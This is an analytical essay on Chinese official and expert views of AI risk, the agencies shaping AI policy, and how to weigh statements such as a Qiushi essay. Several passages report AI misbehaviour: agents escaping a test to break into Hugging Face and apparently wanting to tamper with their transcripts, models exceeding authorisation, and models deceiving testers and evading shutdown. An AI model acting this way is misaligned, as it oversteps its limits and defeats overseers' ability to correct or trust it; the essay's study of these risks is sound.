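# Chinese views on AI risk and governance, and how international negotiations represent them

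## Who speaks for China on AI, and what it means to be represented

Some people in China see artificial intelligence mainly as a way to raise industrial output. Others worry about rumours, fraud or lost jobs, and some think people could lose control of the technology altogether. Foreign governments hear little of this directly because they deal with the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs), which normally presents a single position. An official promise may have broad support inside China or very little, so anyone drafting an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has reason to ask which.

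### How the Party centre and the ministries make AI policy

The Party's Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, both headed by Xi Jinping, set the direction of AI policy. Below them are Party commissions on cyberspace, science, the economy and foreign affairs. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, and the ministries and agencies write nearly all the regulations. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to this bureaucracy, places real power with the Party, which works through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies. The top leaders rarely deal with regulatory detail. The Politburo's 2025 meeting on AI development and safety was its first devoted to the subject since 2018, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

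| Body | Main work on AI | What it mostly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding rules; registers and tests models before release | Control of online content and, more recently, of other risks |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Civilian intelligence at home and abroad; some testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Protection of Party rule, state secrets and networks |
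| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning; coordinates AI policy across ministries | Rapid adoption throughout the economy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses, technical standards, certification | Rapid adoption in industry |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding, long-range advice, early ethics rules | Scientific progress under some ethical review |
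| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | AI diplomacy | International rules that China helps to write |

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, places the CAC and the MSS in a "control" camp and the NDRC and MIIT in a "speed" camp. Americans argue about whether to slow AI development until they can make it safe, while Chinese officials, in Lee's account, argue about how to spread AI quickly without weakening the Party's hold on information, data and social order.

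An essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, is good evidence for the control side. It appeared in September 2026 in a CAC magazine and describes six kinds of risk, starting with political security. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's warning that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". The other five are cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology restrictions, strain on law and social governance, and changes in warfare. None of the six headings is about an AI system escaping human direction. Chen called for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a monitoring platform, faster legislation and more research on chips and software, but did not propose slowing down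 AI development.

On the speed side, ChatGPT's debut exposed an alarming gap with the United States, and the leadership apparently responded by asking the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across government. According to Sheehan, no public document records the assignment, and outsiders don't know how the coordination works. The NDRC also leads "AI+", the State Council's 2025 programme for putting AI into every industry. According to Lee, the programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

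The two camps overlap, as Lee concedes. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for getting large models into factories, lists the CAC as a co-author. The NDRC's 2026 work report called for AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI risks, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The labels are a fair guide to which worry comes first in a given office, but probably not to much else.

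The science ministry's role is harder to define, and foreign officials who look there for the "safety people" may be a few years out of date. The ministry was probably the lead author of the 2017 national AI plan, its expert committees wrote early ethical principles, and it pushed for compulsory ethics review of sensitive research. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has served as the office of a Party commission on science and technology and has had less to do with regulation. MIIT took the lead on the final ethics review rule in 2025. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that MIIT also announced ethics reviews in several cities in August 2026.

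The foreign ministry runs AI diplomacy through its Department of Arms Control, whose head carries the title of coordinator for AI affairs. According to Sheehan, the people best placed to engage with Americans, here and throughout the system, often lack real power, while those who have it often lack the experience or the wish to engage. Sheehan also warns that outsiders can barely see the internal politics and that parts of the account are informed speculation. Sources differ even on the CAC's position. Sheehan describes it as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, now under Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi, and MIIT's plan also uses that name for it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts it directly under the Party's propaganda department. Sheehan's version fits the official name better, though both treat the CAC as primarily a Party body and secondarily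 a regulator.

### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), where English has two. "Safety" in English suggests accidents and unintended harm, and "security" suggests an adversary. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, one of the meetings that set national strategy, called on the state to 建立人工智能安全监管制度. A translator can fairly write either of these:

- "Establish an AI safety oversight system."
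- "Establish an AI security oversight system."

An English reader who sees "safety" imagines inspectors testing models for dangerous failures. "Security" could just as well describe an office that guards the state against subversion and spies. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, chose "safety" and noted that the official study materials class the matter under both public safety and national security, next to cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. An analyst interviewed by China Media Project also took the phrase to mean public safety rather than the policing of content. That reading seems likelier in context, though the grammar allows both.

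Official English is no more consistent. The English contents list of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, uses "AI safety risks". *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025), a report in the state-run China Daily on a change to the Cybersecurity Law, uses "artificial intelligence security risks". When Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used both "safety" and "security".

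The meaning of *anquan* narrows in the common compound *guojia anquan* (国家安全), which translates as "national security" or "state security". Decoding China's *Security*, a dictionary entry on official vocabulary, argues from the 2015 National Security Law that the compound ultimately means security for the Party.

The difference affects what developers have to test. China Media Project reviewed standards that the CAC released in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. They require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly, covering 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, including "undermining national unity and social stability". A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, puts the democratisation of Taiwan under that heading. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET,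 a Georgetown University research centre, likewise traces the generative AI standards to the leadership's worry about output the Party finds objectionable.

Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety overlap somewhat more than China Media Project allows when it concludes that a shared idea is largely imagined. Sheehan agrees that the CAC spent most of the past five years on political content, but also finds that in roughly the last two it has taken on psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the hazards of AI agents, and that its standards body's framework includes loss of control. The political concerns remain, so a Chinese official who mentions *anquan* in a speech may mean any or all of these things.

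### The risks under discussion

"AI risk" covers at least five different worries. The one with the longest regulatory history in China is about content and social stability, the worry that AI will produce or spread material the authorities consider false, hostile or unsettling. According to Lee's summary, Chen gave the example of a convincing fake of a senior leader that spreads quickly and sets off unrest.

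Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or designing a pathogen. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, increase this risk because users can remove the safeguards. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about this among Chinese technical experts and policy advisers.

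Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Parts of this idea appeared fairly early in Chinese technical documents. Ng describes a February 2024 document in which TC260 told developers to watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification in the long run, but gave no concrete tests.

Job loss has moved up the official agenda more recently. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of government documents, lists State Council opinions on AI and employment from October 2026. Military escalation, the danger that AI in weapons or command systems starts or speeds up a conflict, appeared in official documents earlier. The same index lists a Chinese position paper on military AI from 2021. It is doubtful that the armed forces share the diplomats' concern, since Lee finds little sign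 in the army's public doctrine of anyone there arguing for restraint.

Chinese official lists of AI risks also tend to include being cut off from foreign technology, which few Western lists do. Chen's fourth risk was of this kind, and TC260's framework counts export controls as a threat to supply chains. An American delegation might come to talks on "AI risks" expecting to discuss models escaping human control and find that the Chinese delegation expects to discuss access to chips.

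### Whose views, and in what kind of meeting

Four groups' views matter here: officials, experts (scholars, policy advisers and technical researchers outside government office), companies and their engineers, and the general public. Their views can differ a good deal, so no one group's view should be taken as "the Chinese view". In *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan told Thompson (2026) that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, and that China's political leadership has not organised its thinking around AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). But Thompson, drawing on a leaked investor meeting from May 2026, describes the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, as devoted to building AGI.

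The groups also overlap, which makes it harder to count who holds which view. Ten of the seventeen companies behind the December 2024 pledge helped write the CAC standards that they must meet. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, led one expert draft of a national AI law and has also sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. The public is by far the largest group (Chen said more than 500 million people in China have used AI products), but it has the least access to negotiators.

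Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are official negotiations between governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports one example, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two countries agreed to in September 2026. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve experts but no officials, while Track 1.5 talks, also unofficial, include both. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state to anything. A professor at a Track 2 meeting formally speaks for nobody else, which can make the conversation franker, though the professor may still be careful because there could be consequences at home.

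### What counts as being represented

Political theorists have argued for decades about what it takes for one person to represent another. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Two of the kinds of representation Pitkin distinguishes matter most here. Representation is descriptive when the representative shares the background, experience or interests of the people represented, and substantive when the representative pushes for what serves them.

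Suppose a factory plans to bring in new machines and the night shift wants a say. If the managers pick a night-shift worker who agrees to everything they propose, the shift has descriptive representation but no substantive representation. The reverse is true if a lawyer who has never worked nights argues for exactly what the shift voted for. A Chinese delegation could succeed or fail at either kind of representation. Adding an AI engineer would make the delegation look more like the industry, but would not improve the industry's substantive representation if the engineer read out the ministry's brief.

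The substantive test has a difficulty that matters more for China than for most countries. Theorists disagree about whether people's interests are what they say they want or what is good for them. If interests are what is good for people, a ruling party can claim to represent the public well and no survey could refute it. This section uses what people say they want, because evidence can then count for or against such a claim. However, what people say in public under censorship may not be what they want.

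Pitkin also described a formal side to representation, consisting of authorization (how someone came to hold the role) and accountability (whether the represented can punish them or get answers from them). It would be easy to stop there, observe that China holds no competitive national elections, and declare the matter closed. But no country elects its arms-control negotiators. American delegates, too, are appointees who speak for their government. The useful comparison lies further down, in whether anyone at home can contradict the delegates, and in what happens to those who do. Four questions bring this out, and they apply to any negotiation:

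1. **Who chose the speakers?** A ministry, a company, a foreign host and a professional association will each choose different people. The choice also determines who is missing.
2. **Can they disagree with the government?** The best evidence is a case in which someone did so publicly and kept their post. Silence could mean agreement or caution.
3. **Do their positions match opinion at home?** This is the substantive test, and it requires some independent measure of what experts, companies and the public think. A delegation can pass it even if the answers to the first two questions are discouraging.
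4. **Can outsiders check?** Someone beyond the delegation needs access to the participant list, the positions taken and the evidence about opinion at home.

The fourth limits how well anyone can answer the other three. No one has publicly described the NDRC's coordinating role, which may determine whose view prevails before a delegation leaves Beijing. CSET observed in December 2025 that China's standards-setting body had recently become less transparent.

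## How to weigh an official Chinese statement on AI risk

A speech by Xi Jinping carries much more weight than a post on a state newspaper's social media account, though both are official Chinese statements. It helps to first rank a statement about AI risk roughly by authority, and then to check its author, audience and exact Chinese wording, whether other bodies have repeated it, and whether rules or funding followed.

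### A rough order of authority

These are the main types of source, with the most politically authoritative first.

1. Xi's speeches. Other officials quote them and don't contradict them in public. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, and Party writers have repeated the formula since.
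2. Central documents and binding rules. Plenum decisions and State Council plans tell the whole bureaucracy what to pursue. Regulations from a body such as the CAC let officials punish a company that ignores them.
3. Signed essays by ministers. A minister can commit one ministry. Others may want something different, and the essay doesn't settle the argument between them.
4. Articles in Party journals. The most important is *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal. It describes itself as "an official publication of the Central Committee", in a passage that 万维's *《求是(英文版)》信息* (2024), a guide for contributors, reproduces. But the articles vary in standing. Tracking People's Daily's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition* went through one issue and found a piece by the journal's editorial department next to articles by named authors, one of them rather critical of Chinese basic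 research. An article in *Qiushi* has satisfied its editors, which is a long way short of adoption by the Central Committee.
5. Standards and technical frameworks, such as those from TC260. Their drafters are fairly junior politically, though engineers may have to live with the results.
6. Foreign ministry briefings. The spokesperson is the best authority on what China wants other governments to hear that day. The answer depends a good deal on the question and on the state of relations.
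7. State newspapers and state-linked social media accounts. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a typical post from 10 September. Guangming Online's account had reposted a *Global Times* summary of an Axios article about three researchers at the American company Anthropic, who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The opinion in the post is American, so it is poor evidence of a Chinese one, though it does suggest that censors were content to let the warning circulate.

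This order ranks statements by political authority, but a low-ranked statement can have more practical effect than a high-ranked one. TC260's framework ranks low, and DataGuidance's *China: Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes the first version as neither a law nor a national standard. Yet Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after the CAC issued its rules on generative AI, it stopped rushing to make binding law and kept its influence by updating this framework each year. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expects the five risk levels in version 2.0 to lead to new national and industry standards (*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). TC260 may therefore be a better guide than *Qiushi* to what a Chinese developer will have to test next year.

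### What to check

It helps to check first whether the byline names a real person. 蔡's *中共內部的政治暗碼* ("Political codes inside the Chinese Communist Party"), an explainer from Taiwan's Academia Sinica, describes bylines in the Party press that look like a journalist's name but belong to a writing group, a team that drafts for an institution or a senior politician. The name is usually a pun on the institution's. Zhong Zuwen (仲祖文), for example, sounds like a shortened form of "Central Organisation Department writing group". 蔡 says institutions write this way because Party norms of unity make it awkward to argue openly for a department's interests or criticise other officials. A reader who can decode the pun can tell which office is behind the article.

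The tone of an official statement depends largely on its audience. By the time Xi and Donald Trump met in September 2026, American officials had begun to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and reporters asked what Beijing thought. The foreign ministry answered that China "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). This was a courtesy to a negotiating partner, and the spokesperson kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. The answer does not show that Beijing expects superintelligence soon.

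The next step is to find the original Chinese text, because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security" and English headlines tend to obscure how certain a statement is. Chinese officials can write that there are already signs of a danger (已有迹象), that it may occur (可能), or that nobody can rule it out, and the headlines report all three as "China warns".

A repeated statement matters most when a different body repeats it, since a reprint by the original publisher shows only that its position hasn't changed. A phrase that first appears in an expert's commentary and later in a ministry's document has gained authority, even if the wording is identical.

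Checking whether a statement led to rules or funding takes longest. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by an agent and to recover from it, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They are better evidence of official concern than strong language because they require developers to act. Funding is harder to trace from outside, but research grants, test centres and new posts would also be evidence of concern.

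An institution can also acknowledge a risk without treating it as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

### A worked example: the Qing Yuan essay

Issue 22 of *Qiushi*, dated 16 November 2026, carried an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Most of it will be familiar to anyone who follows Chinese diplomacy. Qing Yuan begins with four challenges: the technology keeps changing, its risks cross borders, developing countries are falling behind, and societies disagree about ethics. Qing Yuan then criticises existing institutions as slow, fragmented and weak at enforcement, and complains about unnamed countries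 that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The essay ends with proposals.

Foreign readers noticed one sentence near the end of the paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. More alarming still, Qing Yuan writes, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*, discussed below), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks that threaten human survival may even appear. Qing Yuan presents the signs of escape as already visible, but the unexpected goals and the threat to survival only as possibilities. The sentence has about 70 characters, in an essay of nearly 4,000.

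The threat to survival also serves as Qing Yuan's most serious reason for international governance of the kind China favours. Qing Yuan's next point is that all these risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone.

None of the proposals deals specifically with that threat. The closest is a call, worded much like Xi's July speech, for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Qing Yuan also wants countries to share tools for tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, let each state choose its own regulatory model, leave industry room to experiment, and give poorer countries computing power and training. Qing Yuan does not mention a pause, a limit on training runs or inspection of laboratories. Qing Yuan regrets that distrust between the great powers has held up joint risk assessment and controls on military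 AI, but wants cooperation to begin with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, which would leave the risk to human survival until later. This cooperation would go through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

Qing Yuan may well be a pen name, but there is no public proof that it belongs to an institution. The essay lists no post or affiliation for the author, as it usually would for a scholar or official writing under their own name. *Qiushi*'s website also uses bylines that plainly aren't people's names, including the title of one of its columns. But unlike "Zhong Zuwen", "Qing Yuan" isn't an obvious pun on the name of an office. Until someone identifies the writer, the essay has only the authority of the journal's editors, and it would be a mistake to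 credit it to a ministry or to Xi.

The website ran a shortened version on 27 November, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The editors credited Qing Yuan and linked to the original. They kept the four challenges, with the sentence on human survival unchanged, but cut everything after them, including all the proposals. This makes the short version more alarming than the journal article. The repetition adds little weight because it came from the same publisher, though the editors had eleven days to soften the sentence and didn't.

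Earlier articles are better evidence that the theme had spread. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"; 彭 and 曾, 2026). The English version, *Superintelligence development* (Zeng and Peng, 2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In July two OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Qiushi*'s website responded with a commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026). 钟言 contrasted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control with the doubts of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and concluded that more and more people see the risk as real. 钟言 then used the break-in to criticise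 the United States for leaving AI to the market.

The *Guangming Daily*, another central newspaper, followed in August with 曹's (2026) report, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* ("When AI starts to overstep"). The report described British government tests in which American models went beyond their authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. One Chinese expert told 曹 that it mattered less whether AI had suddenly gone out of control than that its ability to act alone was crossing a new threshold while existing safeguards had fallen somewhat behind.

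These writers mostly attributed the gravest possibilities to named scientists and executives, many of them foreign. Qing Yuan, writing in the Party's own journal, stated the threat to human survival directly, without attributing the claim to anyone. The phrase was not new. In 2025 Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity, explained a principle in TC260's framework as a guard against runaway risks to human survival, according to China Daily, and the CAC's website published an expert interpretation in similar terms.

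According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that some may read the sentence as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it, and that Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. Both readings can be right, because Sheehan is only comparing the essay with what outlets of similar rank had published before, and the history above supports that comparison. The cautious reading, that the leadership has not changed its mind, seems right for now. Where Qing Yuan recommends action on human control, the recommendations are Xi's. The survival language appearing in a speech by Xi, a central document or a rule would be evidence of a shift, but three weeks after publication it is too early to expect that.

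The dispute over 智能爆发 is about how strong a claim the sentence makes. "Intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing better machines until they far surpassed human intelligence. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which need only mean that AI improves very fast. *Baofa* can mean either, since Chinese speakers use it for volcanic eruptions, outbreaks of war and many kinds of sudden surge. Qing Yuan says earlier in the essay that advanced agents already show features of continuous self-evolution, which supports "explosion". But the essay never defines the term, and none of its proposals concerns AI that builds AI. "Intelligence explosion" is probably the better translation, though not by much. The Chinese sentence includes the threat to human survival under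 either translation.

### Three messages from September 2026

The researchers' warnings in early September came with proposals to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Xi and Trump were due to meet later that month. In those weeks, Chinese official bodies issued three messages that seem hard to reconcile.

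Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September is about enemies and disorder, and none of its six categories of risk is AI escaping human control. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that Chen never mentions human extinction and worries most about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" that could upset social stability. According to The Straits Times, the essay does name two of the most advanced American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, whereas the researchers at Anthropic feared that such models would escape their makers. Chen's focus is unsurprising, because he is the minister in charge of counter-espionage and was writing in a magazine of the agency that polices the internet.

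TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework the same month. The series is useful for following official thinking on loss of control because each version can be compared with the last. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a trigger, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adopted the governing principle "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and its appendix on trustworthy AI required ultimate human control. Version 3.0 warned that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. This is closer to Good's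 idea than the leap in version 2.0, which had no stated cause.

Biological risk has a less straightforward history. Version 1.0 already listed help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the possible misuses of AI. Version 2.0 went into more detail about how this might happen. It described a loss of control over knowledge of these weapons and of missiles, and explained that the broad datasets used for training may contain the basics, according to China Daily. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sheehan and Singer also found a new warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but they thought the suggested countermeasure, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from such models, was unsatisfying. In 2026, the regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks by 10 September, according to the list of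 briefs in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. This was about two weeks before the newsletter covered version 3.0. The regulator was therefore still concerned about biological risk, but this does not show that version 3.0 changed the text on it.

Most English readers know the third message, a rebuff that seems to have come from the foreign ministry, only by the word "fearmongering". Thorbecke writes that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as fearmongering and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. She attributes the word to "China" and "Beijing", so anyone relying on it should check the ministry's transcript for the reporter's question and the original Chinese. The *Global Times*, which had relayed the researchers' warnings, took a similar line. According to a Reuters headline, it blasted Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

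Much of the apparent conflict arises because the statements have different audiences and subjects. Chen was addressing officials who guard networks and public order, TC260 writes for developers and testers, and the rebuff was for foreigners who wanted China to accept a slowdown just before a summit. A government can believe that AI might escape control and still distrust a rival's proposal to slow down, particularly when the rival is ahead and restricts that government's access to chips.

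Some conflict remains if "fearmongering" covered the warnings as well as the proposed remedy, as Thorbecke's wording suggests, because the framework describes a rather similar danger. Chen's list of the main risks AI poses to the state is also evidence about priorities, since he would probably have given loss of control a heading if he believed it was among the most pressing. The best reading is that technical regulators consider the danger serious enough to plan for, the security ministry puts other risks first, and diplomats will not let Americans use the danger as grounds for holding China back. The *Qiushi* essay, published two months after the September rebuff, suggests that Party writers were still allowed to raise the subject.

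### Common mistakes

A sentence quoted alone can make a speaker seem more or less worried about AI risk than the full statement does. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation, including Xi's July call to "forestall loss of control". The collection is useful but selective. Xi made four points in that speech, and the first was about openness and innovation. In the *Guangming Daily* report, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that in the age of AI, failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity. This sounds reckless on its own, but Xiao immediately adds that AI development cannot last if people neglect safety.

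An official statement may also leave out a risk that the government takes seriously. Chen's failure to mention extinction doesn't mean that Chen thinks it impossible, still less that the Chinese government does. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 is a clearer case. According to Concordia AI, it flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but left out AI's part in biological and nuclear threats and in cyber misuse. TC260 had described a biological danger from AI in version 2.0 that September, but a reader who knew only the white paper might conclude that Beijing saw none.

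People also still quote documents that later ones have superseded. Those who cite version 1.0 of the framework as China's position miss two rounds of changes, and those who dismiss every version as voluntary overlook the May 2026 guidelines on agents. The legal position may change again soon, since Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

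## Where Chinese scholars and policy experts disagree

Chinese scholars and policy advisers argue about AI risk in print, under their own names, and sometimes in the same issue of a Party journal. They disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, how urgent that danger is compared with others, and what to do. An expert's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answers to the other two. For example, Zeng Yi is among the most worried scientists in China but thinks that today's models understand nothing, and several people who call AI a tool still want governments to prepare for it to misbehave.

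### How likely is loss of control?

Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In the January 2026 *People's Daily* interview, Zeng distinguished AGI, a tool of roughly human ability, from superintelligence, which would surpass people at everything and develop its own consciousness. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Zeng expects the usual method of teaching models human values through human feedback to fail for superintelligence. Zeng saw early warning signs in research where current models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour when they detected a test.

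In late April Zeng joined a panel that US Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said people could lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by being unable to tell whether, when and how to step in. Neither requires superintelligence. Zeng fears that people will misjudge present systems, which only process information, because companies want the public to believe these systems understand. Zeng also argued that provably 100% safe AI may be impossible, citing Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of mathematical proof. This goes further than the theorems, which rule out a method for settling every question about every program but still allow engineers to prove specific properties of specific systems.

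Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has given similar warnings. In June 2025 he said that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks", according to MIRI. A month later he said that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees (Yicai's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). In April 2026 he attended a scientists' meeting in London that dealt mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. This doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind, since the meeting had its own agenda.

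Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, took nearly the opposite view in the June 2026 issue of *Red Flag Manuscript*, a Party theory journal. Yang describes a large model as a statistical system that compresses data, extracts patterns and makes predictions. In Yang's view, it has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility, and in Marxist terms it is a new tool of production. Yang thinks that both panic about machines replacing humans and the belief that algorithms can solve everything come from ignorance of the technology, and that either could lead to strategic misjudgment.

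Zeng would accept much of this description of current models, so the dispute is over whether a system without a mind can escape control. Yang doesn't discuss that possibility, though the essay ends with a call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The break-in at Hugging Face a month later is awkward for Yang's argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked the platform without being instructed to and didn't need to be conscious to do it.

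The journal's editors invited three scholars to write, and not all of them shared Yang's calm. Wang Xiaowei argued that AI is more than an ordinary technical upgrade because it changes people's basic situation. Wang fears a slower process than a machine revolt, in which people confide in chatbots instead of each other and hand over their writing, reasoning and judgment until they are no longer really in charge. The view that fear of AI is confusion is therefore best attributed to Yang rather than to *Red Flag Manuscript* as a whole.

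Others accept that AI is a tool but still see reason for caution. In a September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading society, Zhou Li called AI an advanced tool made by humans, then described laboratory experiments in which models departed from their goals, exploited flaws, concealed information and tended to evade shutdown commands. Zhou thinks this behavior calls for great vigilance. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) that language models lack genuine perception, but that people must still keep control of them. By contrast, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, left open in the journal *Qunzhong* in August whether AI could one day match human intuition and feeling.

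Confidence in the state may also make loss of control seem unlikely. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. This only works if somebody notices in time. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, none of OpenAI's agents alerted a human, and outside investigators found that at least a fifth showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts.

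### Why the expected route to AGI matters

Many leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to come through robots and contact with the physical world. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) contrasts this with the common view in American labs that AI will improve itself mainly by writing code and doing AI research.

Chinese researchers describe a loop in which a model that handles text, images and sound predicts the effect of an action, a robot performs the action, and the result becomes training data for the next round. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University describes three stages, in which AI interacts first with people through language, then with a virtual world, and finally with the physical one. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also makes physical interaction the last stage. Yao considers physical interaction crucial but expects large models to remain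 the foundation. The idea has also reached the top leadership through Zheng Nanning, who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, and who briefed the Politburo in April 2025.

Scientists who hold this view have less reason to fear an intelligence explosion, because robots gather experience much more slowly than software runs. Qian describes the Chinese loop as far slower to close. That would leave more time to test systems and write rules, and it probably makes catastrophic loss of control seem remote. The danger might also seem easier to notice early, because a fleet of learning robots is harder to overlook than a program in a data centre.

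The embodied view could lead people to watch the wrong developments, though Yao's warnings show that it doesn't make them complacent. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that reported a system able to discover more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute called its method a "self-evolving closed loop" and presented it as a contribution to the government's AI+ targets, without using the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Many Americans would see the system as an early step towards the recursive self-improvement they fear.

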